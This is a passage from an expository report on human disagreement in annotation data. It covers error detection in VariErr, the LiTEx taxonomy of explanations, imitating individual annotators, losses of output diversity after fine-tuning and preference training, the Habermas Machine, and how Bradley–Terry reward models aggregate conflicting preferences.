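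If everybody perceives the same answer and misses it by chance, the judgments should form a single bell curve. If people read the sentences in different ways, a mixture of curves should fit better:

p(x) = w₁ N(x; μ₁, σ₁) + w₂ N(x; μ₂, σ₂) + …

Here N is a bell curve with center μ and width σ, and the weight w is roughly the share of people in that cluster. For each sentence pair, the researchers set aside ten judgments, fitted a single curve and a mixture to the rest, and checked which made the ten more probable. A mixture can always fit the judgments used to build it at least as well as a single curve, but it predicts new judgments better only if the extra clusters appear in them too.

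Most pairs needed only one curve. In 20% of pairs, the mixture had a second curve with a weight above 0.2, and a third curve of any size was rare. Mixtures with extra curves generally predicted the held-out judgments better. In one pair with more than one curve, people disagreed about whether swatting something is necessarily forceful.

The test shows that a split found in some workers recurs in others from the same pool. No one judged a pair twice, so we don't know whether individuals would stay on the same side. Two curves may also fit better than one even when workers share an opinion, because the slider stops at 50, so confident answers pile up there and trail off toward the middle. And if some people in every sample use "contradiction" as D does, their misreading will recur as reliably as a real difference of interpretation.

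### When annotators reject their own labels

Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, used explanations to separate errors from plausible variation. They built VariErr, the dataset that Chew and colleagues later reanalysed, in two rounds:

1. Four annotators labeled 500 sentence pairs. They could choose more than one label for a pair, and wrote one sentence to explain each label. This produced 1,933 explanations.
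2. At least a month later, the same four people saw all the explanations for each pair, without names, and judged whether each one made sense for its label. This produced 7,732 judgments.

A label counts as an error if nobody who gave it to that pair approves their own explanation in the second round.

In one example, the premise is that a newspaper might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents apiece for preprints, and the hypothesis is that preprints can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose neutral because the premise gives only the lowest price. Another chose contradiction because the text gives the price in cents, not dollars, but later rejected that explanation. The fourth chose entailment, but all four annotators later rejected the explanation for it. Entailment and contradiction therefore both count as errors, even though two of the other annotators thought the explanation for contradiction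 made sense.

Annotators failed to approve 221 of their own 1,933 explanations. The table counts each label once per sentence pair, however many people chose it.

| Label | Labels given | Errors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 263 | 53 | 20% |
| Neutral | 403 | 23 | 6% |
| Contradiction | 212 | 53 | 25% |
| Total | 878 | 129 | 15% |

With the errors removed, each pair still had 1.5 labels on average, so most of the variation remained. These figures don't apply to NLI in general, because Weber-Genzel and colleagues drew the pairs from items on which earlier annotators had disagreed.

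In the second round, annotators saw other people's reasons before judging their own, so the one who gave up on "contradiction" may have noticed a mistake or found the case for "neutral" more convincing. Telling these two possibilities apart would require annotators to label the sentences again before seeing anyone else's explanation.

The rule also keeps any mistake that its author stands by. For 92 explanations of "neutral", the author approved the explanation but fewer than two of the other three annotators did. Some of these may express a minority view and others a lasting misunderstanding. Weber-Genzel and colleagues calculated that requiring approval from two other annotators would leave 642 of the 878 labels and raise Krippendorff's alpha from 0.35 to 0.69, compared with 0.50 when authors judge their own explanations. Removing explanations that other people reject will leave more agreement,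 so the increase doesn't show that peers judge better.

VariErr can be used to test how well simpler methods find errors. Each method below ranked all 878 labels by how suspicious they were, and the table shows how many of each method's top 100 were errors.

| Method | Errors in the top 100 |
|---|---|
| Random order | 15 |
| Best of three methods that track how a small neural network learns the labels | 24 |
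| Labels that the fewest of 100 crowd workers chose | 35 |
| Labels that the fewest of the four annotators chose | 42 |
| GPT-4, reading the explanations | 46 |
| Labels whose explanations had the fewest approvals from other annotators | 47 |

Fewer than half of the rarest labels were errors by this definition, so a developer who deleted them would mostly delete labels that someone still defended a month later. Having GPT-4 read the explanations was only slightly better for finding errors than counting the four annotators' labels, although GPT-4 is far less capable than current models.

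### The same label for different reasons

People can also agree on a label without agreeing on why it is right. To study this, Hong and several of the same colleagues developed a taxonomy of explanations, published in *LiTEx* (2025). Six of its eight categories rely on the text alone:

- two expressions refer to the same thing
- the sentences have the same meaning but different grammar
- words are related in meaning
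- the text implies something without stating it
- the text doesn't mention something
- two claims logically exclude each other

The other two rely on knowledge of the world, either everyday facts or norms and typical causes.

In one example, two people explained the same label and highlighted the same words, "sweatshirt" and "tank top". One wrote that people don't usually wear the two together, and the other wrote that nobody wears a tank top in Alaska.

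The researchers classified the explanations for 1,002 sentence pairs, each with a fixed label and three explanations. In 613 pairs (61%), the explanations fell into more than one category. This was most common for entailment (78%) and least common for neutral (48%), where people usually just note what is missing from the text. The researchers had split some long explanations into parts, so one person could supply two categories, but this created only 102 extra explanations. Even if each had turned a uniform pair into a mixed one, about half the pairs would still be mixed without them.

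Two trained coders agreed closely on the categories, with a kappa of 0.86, but some distinctions are narrow. "Tall and short are not the same" counts as a point about word meaning, while "a man cannot be both tall and short at the same time" counts as a logical conflict. Many readers would call these the same reason, so the 61% probably includes some differences that are mainly in phrasing.

A larger problem is that the people who wrote these explanations had not chosen the labels. The results therefore show that a label can have several justifications, but not that people reach it by different reasoning. Hong and colleagues addressed this by applying the taxonomy to VariErr and to LiveNLI, a smaller dataset of crowd workers' judgments. In both datasets, people explained labels they had chosen themselves. The table shows how often two annotators gave the same category of reason, depending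 on how four annotators' labels were divided.

| Labels | VariErr | LiveNLI |
|---|---|---|
| All four the same | 76% | 62% |
| Three against one | 60% | 56% |
| Two against two | 56% | 60% |
| Three different labels | 50% | 54% |

Even when all four annotators chose the same label, about a quarter of annotator pairs in VariErr and over a third in LiveNLI gave different kinds of reason. In LiveNLI, people who agreed on the label were hardly more likely to share a kind of reason than people who didn't. Keeping only the sentence pairs with unanimous labels therefore still leaves differences in reasoning.

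### Adding context or a picture

Annotators disagreed more when they had more context. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski asked about single words, then about sentences containing those words, then about sentences within a whole paragraph. The variance of the judgments rose from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. For example, people shown only the words mostly agreed that "boating" leaves open whether anyone is "picnicking". When a paragraph described boating on a particular canal, one group ruled picnicking out and a smaller group still left it open. If annotators disagreed because they filled gaps in the premise differently, the added information should have reduced their disagreement.

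Paragraphs are also more tiring to read, which could scatter people's answers without giving them different interpretations. The mixture's advantage over a single curve is less sensitive to random scatter. This advantage doubled from words to sentences but was about the same for sentences and paragraphs. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that paragraphs create more rival readings than sentences do, but paragraphs clearly did not reduce disagreement.

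For *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026) took 225 NLI items whose premises were photo captions and whose original label was neutral. Five people judged each hypothesis against the caption and later against the photo, giving a label, an explanation and a confidence score each time. With the photo, disagreement fell on 63 items and rose on 85. Average disagreement rose slightly, by an amount that chance could explain.

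A photo can settle a question the caption left open, but it also shows details that people interpret differently. This may be why the result differs from HealthBench's finding that physicians disagreed more about conversations with missing information. Supplying one missing detail may remove a specific source of disagreement, while a photo or a paragraph adds many details at once.

Riedler and colleagues also compared each person's two explanations on the 170 items where the amount or makeup of disagreement had changed, 850 pairs in all. Both the label and the reason changed in 414 pairs, and both stayed the same in 234. In 157, the person kept the label but gave a different reason. So when people kept their label on these items, they changed their reason about 40% of the time.

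Everyone saw the caption before the photo, and nobody judged the same caption twice, so some of the changes may be occasion noise. People were fairly confident even when they disagreed. Their confidence averaged 4.7 out of 6 on captions that split them three to two, compared with 5.4 when they were unanimous, so low confidence would be a poor guide to which items people dispute.

### Recognizing and imitating an annotator

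People's reasons change with what they are shown, but people also have habits. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (May 2026) tested whether a classifier could identify annotators from their labels and explanations. It used VariErr and a second dataset in which four people used a scale from −5 to 5 to rate whether two questions were paraphrases, and explained each rating.

Because embeddings mostly reflect topic, the researchers removed the part of each explanation's embedding that pointed in the same direction as the embedding of the item itself:

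v = e − (e · s) s

Here e is the embedding of the label and explanation, and s is the embedding of the two sentences, both scaled to length 1. They trained a classifier on half of the items and tested it on the rest. For VariErr, the classifier identified the author from a single explanation 56.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Averaging the embeddings of 50 explanations by the same person raised this to 96.4%, because the topics largely cancel out and the person's habits remain. For the paraphrase task, the classifier identified the author from one explanation 87.5% of the time.

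Annotators may keep these habits across items and still give a different answer when asked about the same item again. For example, an annotator could consistently write "the text doesn't mention" something, yet label the same item differently from one week to the next.

The researchers then trained two small language models, Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B, to imitate each annotator. They began with supervised fine-tuning, using roughly 250 to 300 of that person's answers. They followed this with a method they call cross-annotator preference optimization (CAPO):

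1. Take an item that the target annotator and someone else labeled the same way. (For paraphrases, the ratings could differ by one point.)
2. Treat the target annotator's answer, z⁺, as preferred and the other person's answer, z⁻, as rejected, even though both may be correct.
3. Adjust the model to make z⁺ more probable relative to z⁻.

For each answer, r(z) is the logarithm of its probability under the model being trained, minus the logarithm of its probability under the fine-tuned model they started from. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is:

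loss = −log σ(β [r(z⁺) − r(z⁻)])

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β, set to 0.1, controls how strongly differences count. At the start, both values of r are 0, so σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training raises r(z⁺) to 2 and lowers r(z⁻) to −1, σ becomes 0.57 and the loss falls to 0.55.

The table compares CAPO with fine-tuning alone and with a prompt that contained a written profile of the annotator and 50 of their earlier answers. To test how recognizable the imitations were, another language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, picked the closest match to each one from the four human answers. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

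| Task and model | Same label or rating as the annotator (prompt / fine-tuning / CAPO) | Matched to the right annotator (prompt / fine-tuning / CAPO) |
|---|---|---|
| NLI, Qwen3 | 54.5% / 63.8% / 62.7% | 28.2% / 30.0% / 32.8% |
| NLI, Llama 3.2 | 41.2% / 51.2% / 51.2% | 27.5% / 28.2% / 29.7% |
| Paraphrase, Qwen3 | 41.5% / 45.0% / 45.5% | 51.0% / 51.2% / 56.0% |
| Paraphrase, Llama 3.2 | 27.3% / 45.0% / 46.0% | 37.0% / 51.2% / 53.0% |

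Most of the improvement in predicting labels comes from fine-tuning, and CAPO adds almost nothing. CAPO does make individual answers slightly more recognizable. For Qwen3 on NLI, it yields 11 more correct matches among 400 answers than fine-tuning does.

The differences from prompting look larger when a classifier judges groups of 20 answers. For Qwen3 on NLI, the classifier gave the intended annotator an average probability of 0.49 with prompting, 0.85 with fine-tuning and 0.87 with CAPO. This measure favors CAPO somewhat, because the researchers used a similar classifier to decide which version of each CAPO model to keep. Prompting also did better with much larger models (70 and 235 billion parameters), so part of its disadvantage comes from the small models in the main comparison.

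### Reasoning or writing style

A model could become recognizable as a particular annotator by copying that person's phrases without learning how they think. In the newspaper example, the two annotators who chose neutral gave the same reason. One wrote that the text mentions only how low the price may be, and the other that it doesn't give the maximum. A model trained by CAPO to imitate one of them would learn to prefer that person's wording, because the two explanations hardly differ in any other way.

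Writing style alone identifies people fairly well. A classifier using simple features such as length, punctuation, hedging words and overlap with the item found the right VariErr annotator 50.2% of the time, not far below the 56.5% for embeddings. After the researchers removed from the embeddings whatever these features could linearly predict, groups of human explanations were still identifiable 98% of the time. But 20 features can't cover every favorite phrase, and the same correction weakened some of CAPO's advantage over fine-tuning, particularly for paraphrases. The researchers acknowledge that their measure combines reasoning with writing habits.

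Hong and colleagues provide the strongest evidence for differences in reasoning, because their categories don't depend directly on wording. Among the LiveNLI annotators who had judged the same 115 items, one relied on norms and typical causes in 54% of explanations and another in 16%. A difference this large is unlikely to come only from phrasing, though some people may find such reasons easier to write down.

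It is less clear whether CAPO learns such differences. In one example, the speaker in the premise guesses that history repeats itself, and the hypothesis says the speaker truly thinks an earlier situation shows this. The human annotator objected that the text doesn't specify what shows it. The fine-tuned model wrote that both sentences suggest history repeats itself, while the CAPO model wrote that the text doesn't mention what the speaker truly thinks. Like the annotator, the CAPO model pointed out missing information, but it named a different gap, so it may have learned a way of reasoning or only a sentence template. Classifying the generated explanations with the LiTEx categories would show whether a model gives each kind of reason as often as the person it imitates. Rewriting all the explanations in one neutral style would test whether their authors are still recognizable.

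### Explanations written after the decision

An explanation may be a justification that the annotator composed after choosing the label rather than the reason for the choice. Researchers try to reduce this risk by collecting the label and explanation together, which Chew and colleagues describe as capturing reasoning at the time of labeling rather than rationalizing it afterward. But an annotator can still choose a label on instinct and invent a reason seconds later. In *LiTEx*, people wrote plausible explanations for labels that others had chosen, which shows how easily people can invent reasons.

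Some explanations do not look as if they were invented to justify a label. D's reason for choosing "contradiction" supports "neutral", and someone inventing an argument would probably have found a better one. The changed reasons in Riedler and colleagues' study are harder to interpret. People may have kept their label because the photo supported it in a new way, or they may have remembered their earlier answer and looked for something in the photo to defend it.

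VariErr's second round addresses part of the objection, because annotators reviewed the explanations and could reject bad ones, including obvious accidents. One annotator explained a label for a pair about Jesuits in Asia by writing that the speaker doesn't understand, though the pair has no such speaker. Everyone rejected this explanation, including the annotator who wrote it. But approving your own explanation shows only that you still find it acceptable, and a good justification invented afterwards would pass as easily as the real reason. Annotators approved 89% of their own explanations, and at least two of the other three annotators approved 83%, so most explanations also convinced people who could not have been remembering the original reasoning.

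A more direct test would change the fact cited in an explanation and ask the annotator again. Suppose Ben rejects runny yolks and gives salmonella as his reason. If he accepts them once he learns the eggs are pasteurized, salmonella probably did influence his answer. If he still rejects them, he may simply dislike runny yolks. The test matters most to developers who want to use explanations to decide which labels to keep, because a label with an invented reason may still express a stable preference.

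## Fine-tuning a language model on several human answers to one prompt

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on the text of people's answers, regardless of why they gave them. When people answer the same prompt differently, the loss function determines what the model learns from their answers.

### What the loss rewards

A language model assigns a probability, q(y | x), to every possible answer y to a prompt x. It produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, so the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The loss for an annotator's answer y is −log q(y | x), which is 0 if the answer has probability 1 and grows as the probability falls.

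Suppose that people give answer y with probability p(y | x). The expected loss is the average over their answers:

L = −Σ p(y | x) log q(y | x)

Adding and subtracting Σ p log p splits this into two parts:

L = −Σ p log p + Σ p log(p / q) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

H(p) is the entropy of the human answers, a measure of how varied they are. It doesn't depend on the model, so training can't reduce it. KL(p ‖ q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the human proportions. It is never negative, and it is 0 only when q equals p for every answer. The model with the lowest possible loss therefore gives each answer, including the mistaken ones, as often as people do.

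Suppose 45% of annotators answer the egg question with "six minutes" and 45% with "ten minutes", both valid, while 10% write "sixty minutes" by mistake. The entropy of the answers is 0.95, using natural logarithms.

| Model | "Six" | "Ten" | "Sixty" | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the annotators | 45% | 45% | 10% | 0.95 |
| Seldom makes the mistake | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% | 1.09 |
| Nearly always says "six" | 90% | 5% | 5% | 1.70 |

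The model in the second row would be better for users, but training favors the one in the first row, whose answer to one user in ten is to boil an egg for sixty minutes. A model that assigned "sixty" zero probability would have infinite loss.

Developers can suppress some errors during text generation by lowering the temperature setting. At temperature T, the program raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to 1. If each egg answer were a single token, a temperature of 0.5 would cut "sixty" from 10% to 2.4%. If the annotators had instead made ten different slips, each 1% of the time, their combined probability would fall from 10% to about 0.25%, so scattered slips are easier to suppress than a mistake many people share.

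A low temperature also makes minority views rarer. If 80% of annotators said "six", 10% said "ten" because of salmonella and 10% said "sixty" by mistake, a temperature of 0.5 would reduce each of the rarer answers to 1.5%. The loss and the temperature affect a minority view and an equally common mistake in the same way, so developers have to remove mistakes before training.

### Several answers to one prompt, or one answer to many prompts

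The derivation doesn't require several answers to the same prompt. If a thousand prompts about boiling eggs each have one answer, and 45% of the answers are "six minutes", a model can learn the proportions from the whole collection, as long as it treats the prompts as alike.

If the fine-tuning data pairs "How long should I boil an egg?" with "six minutes" and "How long do I boil an egg for?" with "ten minutes", the model could learn to connect the difference in answers with the difference in wording. When both answers belong to the same prompt, the wording can't explain the difference.

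Several answers per prompt also limit the damage from memorization. With one answer per prompt and many passes over the data, a model can bring its training loss close to 0 by giving each answer it has seen a probability near 1. With five answers, three of them "six" and two "ten", the average loss on that prompt can't fall below 0.67, the entropy of those five answers. A model that memorizes all five will give "six" a probability of about 60%, a rough estimate of the true proportion. Another remedy is to go through the data only once. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) did this in *Spectrum Tuning*, relying on earlier work suggesting that it encourages well-calibrated probabilities.

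On a fixed budget, though, collecting five answers per prompt instead of one means a fifth as many prompts, so the training data covers fewer subjects. Neither of the two fine-tuning experiments described next compares several answers per prompt with one answer per prompt using the same total number of answers.

### Forty guesses at the next word

In *Learning to vary*, Groot, Lacunes and Ilia (2025) tested the simplest case, in which an answer is one word. They used the Provo Corpus, 55 short passages that researchers had cut off at 2,687 points. At each point, an average of 40 people guessed the next word. After "There are now rumblings that", for example, the listed guesses include 19 different words, and the most common, "are", came from only six people. One listed guess is "ca", probably a "can't" that some program cut in half, and the loss counts it like any other answer.

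Groot and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on the proportions of the guesses. For Mistral 7B, an instruction-tuned model, they made each person's guess a separate training example, which is roughly equivalent. They set aside about a fifth of the passages for testing and sampled 40 words from the model at each point.

They measured fit by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the human and model probabilities. It is 0 if the proportions match and 1 if the human and model answers have no words in common. In the egg example, the distance from the annotators is 0.09 for the model that rarely makes the mistake and 0.45 for the one that nearly always outputs "six".

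| Fine-tuned on | GPT-2 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.607 | 0.812 |
| The actual next word in the passage | 0.612 | 0.805 |
| The most common guess | 0.556 | 0.563 |
| All guesses | 0.550 | 0.499 |
| *Half the people compared with the other half* | *0.443* | *0.443* |

Training on all the guesses gave the best fit, but the most common guess alone produced about 90% of the improvement for GPT-2 and 80% for Mistral. Most of the benefit came from learning what readers typically expect rather than what the passage's author wrote. The less common guesses helped Mistral more than GPT-2. GPT-2's predictions became slightly less varied as they moved closer to people's, so a better fit doesn't always mean more variety.

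A perfect model compared with all 40 people would score below the 0.443 measured between people, because that comparison uses groups of about 20, whose proportions are noisy. Groot and colleagues also varied the number of guesses per context for GPT-2 and found little improvement beyond 16. More guesses per context meant more guesses in total, so this doesn't show how to divide a fixed number of guesses among contexts.

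After this training, Mistral's share of correct answers on 55 factual prompts, such as one about the first country to invade Poland in the Second World War, fell from 59% to 13%. Training on the original passages, which have one continuation each, lowered it from 59% to 23%. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from fine-tuning on this small corpus at all, and only the remaining ten points could be due to the variety of continuations. Groot and colleagues warn that other differences in the data or training may have contributed.

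### Training on many tasks with varied outputs

People rarely give the same full answer word for word, so a model can't learn how common each answer is by counting repeats. It has to learn what kind of answer is plausible. Sorensen and colleagues tried to teach this as a general skill. They assembled more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, including survey responses, preferences between chatbot replies, poems and draws from random distributions.

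Each training sequence usually starts with a description of a task, followed by many outputs in random order, often all from one person. The loss counts only the outputs. For the first output, the model has only the description, so it does best by spreading probability over all the outputs that fit. For later outputs, it can use the earlier ones to narrow its predictions. If the sequence contained Ben's opinions of egg recipes, after two or three the model could predict that he will dislike runny yolks. Pooling everyone's answers would lose track of who said what.

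Sorensen and colleagues applied the method to models from three families, with 8 to 14 billion parameters. They compared each resulting model with its pretrained version, which had learned only to predict text, and its instruction-tuned version, the developer's chat model. On 22 new tasks with many correct answers, they generated 100 answers and counted how many were both correct and different from one another. They also measured how far each model's probabilities were from target proportions on seven other datasets, most of them consisting of human responses. The table gives averages over the three families.

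| Version | Different correct answers, description only | With three examples only | With both | Distance from target proportions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 5.8 | 37.2 | 44.2 | 0.083 |
| Instruction-tuned | 11.7 | 21.5 | 20.7 | 0.228 |
| Spectrum Tuning | 36.7 | 42.1 | 49.2 | 0.069 |

With only a description, the pretrained models gave valid answers less than 20% of the time. The instruction-tuned models gave valid answers more than 70% of the time but often repeated them. With the new method, more than 60% of answers were valid, and about half of those were distinct. This measure of variety is lenient, because it counted two answers as different unless they were identical strings.

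Fine-tuning improved the match to human proportions less than the table suggests. About half of the average gain over the pretrained models comes from predicting random draws from an urn, which involves no human opinions. On people's positions on British political questions, the average distance from the target proportions fell only from 0.143 to 0.141. The large gap is with the instruction-tuned models, which were further from the target proportions than both the pretrained and the fine-tuned models on every dataset.

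Two further tests suggest that the choice of data matters more than putting many outputs in one sequence. When Sorensen and colleagues computed the loss only on the first output, which resembles ordinary fine-tuning, the models still gave 37.9 different correct answers from a description alone. They did worse when also given examples. With equal numbers of training sequences, data that tested knowledge and skills led to 12.7 different correct answers, while the varied tasks led to 21.8.

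People also judged open-ended replies from one model, Gemma. On one set of 100 prompts, the Spectrum-tuned version produced more usable, distinct replies than the pretrained or instruction-tuned version, but on another set it did no better than the pretrained one. It often ignored requests such as "in five words". On general ability tests, the Spectrum-tuned models performed about as well as the pretrained models and worse than the instruction-tuned ones, so they are not ready to replace a chat assistant.

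### The stage at which variety disappears

Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for the point at which instruction-tuned models lose their variety. They chose 53 prompts, each with 50 human stories, from the Reddit story forum used in earlier measurements of human variation. Five pairs of models, each made up of a pretrained model and an instruction-tuned one, wrote 50 stories per prompt. The researchers gave the models the opening words of a different human story each time, because the pretrained models otherwise often produced repetitive text or something other than a story. Some of the variety in the results therefore comes from the human openings.

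In every pair, the instruction-tuned model's stories were less varied in wording and meaning. They covered less of the range of human stories, although more of them fell within that range.

The developers of two OLMo models had published the intermediate versions. Supervised fine-tuning reduced variety somewhat. The next stage, direct preference optimization (DPO), reduced it much more by the measures that compare models with human stories. DPO trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses, with the same loss as CAPO. A model can lower this loss by no longer giving a good answer that people liked slightly less, so the best model no longer necessarily gives answers in the same proportions as people do. A final stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a program can check, had little effect on variety.

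A later paper, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026), shows that the stage at which variety collapses depends on the training data. The researchers followed two versions of Olmo 3 through the same post-training stages and tested them on 15 tasks. They measured variety as the average embedding distance between 16 answers to one prompt. Changes are in percentage points of the pretrained model's variety.

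| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

The Think version trained on about 2.3 million answers written by only two other models, and fine-tuning left it with 38% of the original variety. The Instruct version started from that fine-tuned model and trained on answers from a wider range of sources, which raised the figure to 62%. Supervised fine-tuning can thus restore variety as well as remove it, as the derivation predicts, because it moves a model toward the spread of answers in its data. Karouzos and colleagues caution that part of the recovery may come from retraining a narrowed model, whatever the data.

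Much of the data behind these models came from other language models, so the results don't show the effect of training on several human answers per prompt. But they give a developer who pays for varied answers a reason to check the model again after preference training, since that training may remove the variety. Peeperkorn and colleagues suggest a partial fix. At each token, they average the log probabilities of the instruction-tuned model and its pretrained version, choosing only among tokens that are likely under the instruction-tuned model. This made the stories for each prompt more varied in four of the five pairs, with no apparent loss of quality.

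### Combining answers into one statement

Instead of teaching a model to reproduce each answer, a developer can have it write one answer that the whole group accepts. The best-known attempt is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas and built it on Chinchilla, a language model that was already old when they published. It works as follows:

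1. About five people each write a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A fine-tuned language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A reward model uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects the leading drafts, which the participants then rank themselves.
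5. The participants criticize the winner in writing. The machine drafts revisions, and they vote again.

The team's follow-up, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, attributes most of the machine's success to the simulated election in steps 3 and 4.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In one, 75 groups compared the machine's statements with those of a human mediator and preferred the machine's 56% of the time. The mediators were participants with some training and a financial incentive, and they wrote their statements without a round of criticism, so the result is weak evidence about professional mediators. In three other samples, people preferred the revised statement to the first one 64% to 68% of the time.

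Tessler and colleagues also checked whether the machine's statements left out minority opinions. They used embeddings to place opinions and statements on a line between agreement and disagreement. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 after the criticism.

Mediation also changed people's views. In one sample, the share of groups in which everyone took the same side rose from 23% to 39%. Groups that only read and rated one another's opinions did not converge in this way. A developer who wants independent answers should therefore collect them before any mediation.

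For the egg question, a group statement might be "Six minutes for a runny yolk, or ten if you are worried about salmonella." This gives every user both views in one reply. The sixty-minute slip would probably disappear, since even the person who made it would rank a draft containing it low. But the statement doesn't show how many people held each view, and it would keep a mistake that most of the group believed. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the machine can't check facts.

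Critics have questioned the goal more than the results. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's objection that Habermas did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. It also cites Palomo Hernández, who argues that the choice of training data and voting method builds in a particular idea of what deliberation is for. In response to the general worry about consensus, Tessler and colleagues say that a statement can describe a settled disagreement, and that people may endorse it because they find it fair. Another concern, noted in *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025), is that the machine predicts most people's preferences over the drafts rather than collecting them. The follow-up acknowledges that these predictions may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to express their views.

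Newer systems delegate more of the work to AI. *Habermolt* (2026) argues that an AI mediator saves the mediator's time but not the participants', who must still read, write and come back. It has AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, so the outcome depends on how faithfully a model can represent a particular person. It also describes work by Fish and colleagues on choosing a set of statements that represents a group's opinions proportionally. Such a set would serve a developer who wants to preserve disagreement better than a single compromise would.

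### When variety is a defect

Whether a developer should reproduce, combine or remove differences depends on the prompt. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, sort prompts into eight categories according to what may usefully differ between two answers. Six of them are:

| Kind of prompt | Example | What should vary |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | What is the largest Spanish-speaking country? | Nothing |
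| Several correct answers | Name one Spanish-speaking country. | The answer |
| A problem with one solution | How many divisors does 196 have? | The method |
| Facts about history or society | Why is Isaac Newton famous? | The factual perspective |
| Creative writing | Tell me a riddle. | Theme, tone, structure and so on |
| Advice or opinions | What is a good Mother's Day gift? | The view |

Karouzos and colleagues tried to separate harmful from harmless losses of variety on tasks with checkable answers by comparing the spread of all answers with the spread of correct answers alone. If training only removes errors, correct answers should stay as varied as before. Narrowing among correct answers accounted for less than 10% of the lost variety on one programming test, 38% on another, 57% to 64% on mathematics, and 83% on instructions about format.

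Even in arithmetic, some variety can be useful before the final answer. On a set of school mathematics problems, the pretrained model was right in about 56% of attempts, but taking the most common of its 16 answers raised its accuracy by 24 points, presumably because its wrong answers differed from one another while its correct ones matched. The Think version was right 93% of the time and gained only 0.4 points, because its attempts were nearly identical. On questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions, voting made every model less accurate because the models tended to repeat the misconception, much as most of the students in Romney and colleagues' study named the same wrong actor as the star of *Spartacus*.

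No such check exists for opinions. On PRISM, a dataset that includes conversations about contested values, the Think version lost 78% of the pretrained model's variety. Karouzos and colleagues point out that their measures can't show which perspectives disappeared. A model can lose or keep a viewpoint whether or not its wording becomes less varied.

These results suggest that a developer can train on one checked answer to a factual question, perhaps with several explanations of it. For questions of taste or value, several people's answers are worth keeping after careless errors are removed. Jain and colleagues apply the same distinction when a model generates text. They have the model classify the prompt, then ask it for the kind of variety that suits the category. If the prompt asks for the number of divisors of 196, for example, the responses should use different methods but reach the same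 total.

Many prompts involve both preference and fact. When asked how long to boil an egg, annotators can reasonably recommend six minutes or ten, depending on how firm they like the yolk and how cautious they are about undercooked egg. But an annotator who says the yolk will still be runny after ten minutes is wrong.

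## Reward models trained on conflicting preferences

Many developers also train reward models on people's choices between two outputs. The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores, r_A and r_B, into the probability that someone prefers output A to output B:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Each output has a single score, whoever is judging it, so the model can represent disagreement only as a smaller difference between scores.

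### One score for two kinds of disagreement

Suppose annotators compare "boil the egg for six minutes" with "boil it for ten", and 60% of their choices favor six. If d is the difference between the scores, the average loss is −0.6 log σ(d) − 0.4 log(1 − σ(d)). It is lowest when σ(d) is 0.6, which gives:

d = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

At least two very different populations would produce this result.

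| Population | Choices for "six" | Score difference |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of people always choose "six" and 40% always choose "ten" | 60% | 0.41 |
| Everyone slightly prefers "six" and chooses it 60% of the time | 60% | 0.41 |

A chatbot that always recommends six minutes would give 40% of the first population an answer they firmly reject, while nobody in the second would mind much. The reward model can't distinguish the two populations, but a developer could by asking the same people again.

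Further training can turn a small score difference into a large difference in behavior. Developers usually train a language model to get high scores while penalizing it for moving away from its starting point. In the best solution, each answer's probability is proportional to its starting probability times e^(score/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty. If the two egg answers start out equally probable and β is 1, the model outputs "six" 60% of the time. If β is 0.1, as in the CAPO experiment, it outputs "six" 98% of the time.

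### Pooled preferences as a vote

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, show how this training combines differing preferences. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects annotators' choices but is missing from the training data, such as who the annotator is or which instructions they followed. They prove that a Bradley–Terry model trained on data with hidden context ranks outputs by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each output by its average chance of being preferred to another output.

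The loss function explains why. At its minimum, no change to a single score can reduce the loss. For each output a, this requires:

average over b of σ(r_a − r_b) = average over b of P(a preferred to b)

The left side is the model's predicted win rate for a, and the right side is a's Borda count. Outputs with higher scores always have higher predicted win rates, so the scores and the Borda counts give the same ranking. The proof assumes unlimited data, the same number of comparisons for every pair, and a model that can give any output any score.

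The model has to match each output's average win rate but can be wrong about particular pairs. Suppose 55 people rank six minutes first, eight second and ten last, while 45 rank eight first, ten second and six last. The best-fitting scores are about 0.99 for six minutes, 1.52 for eight and 0 for ten, so the model ranks eight above six even though 55 of the 100 people prefer six.

| Comparison | People's choices | Model's prediction |
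|---|---|---|
| Six over eight | 55% | 37% |
| Six over ten | 55% | 73% |
| Eight over ten | 100% | 82% |

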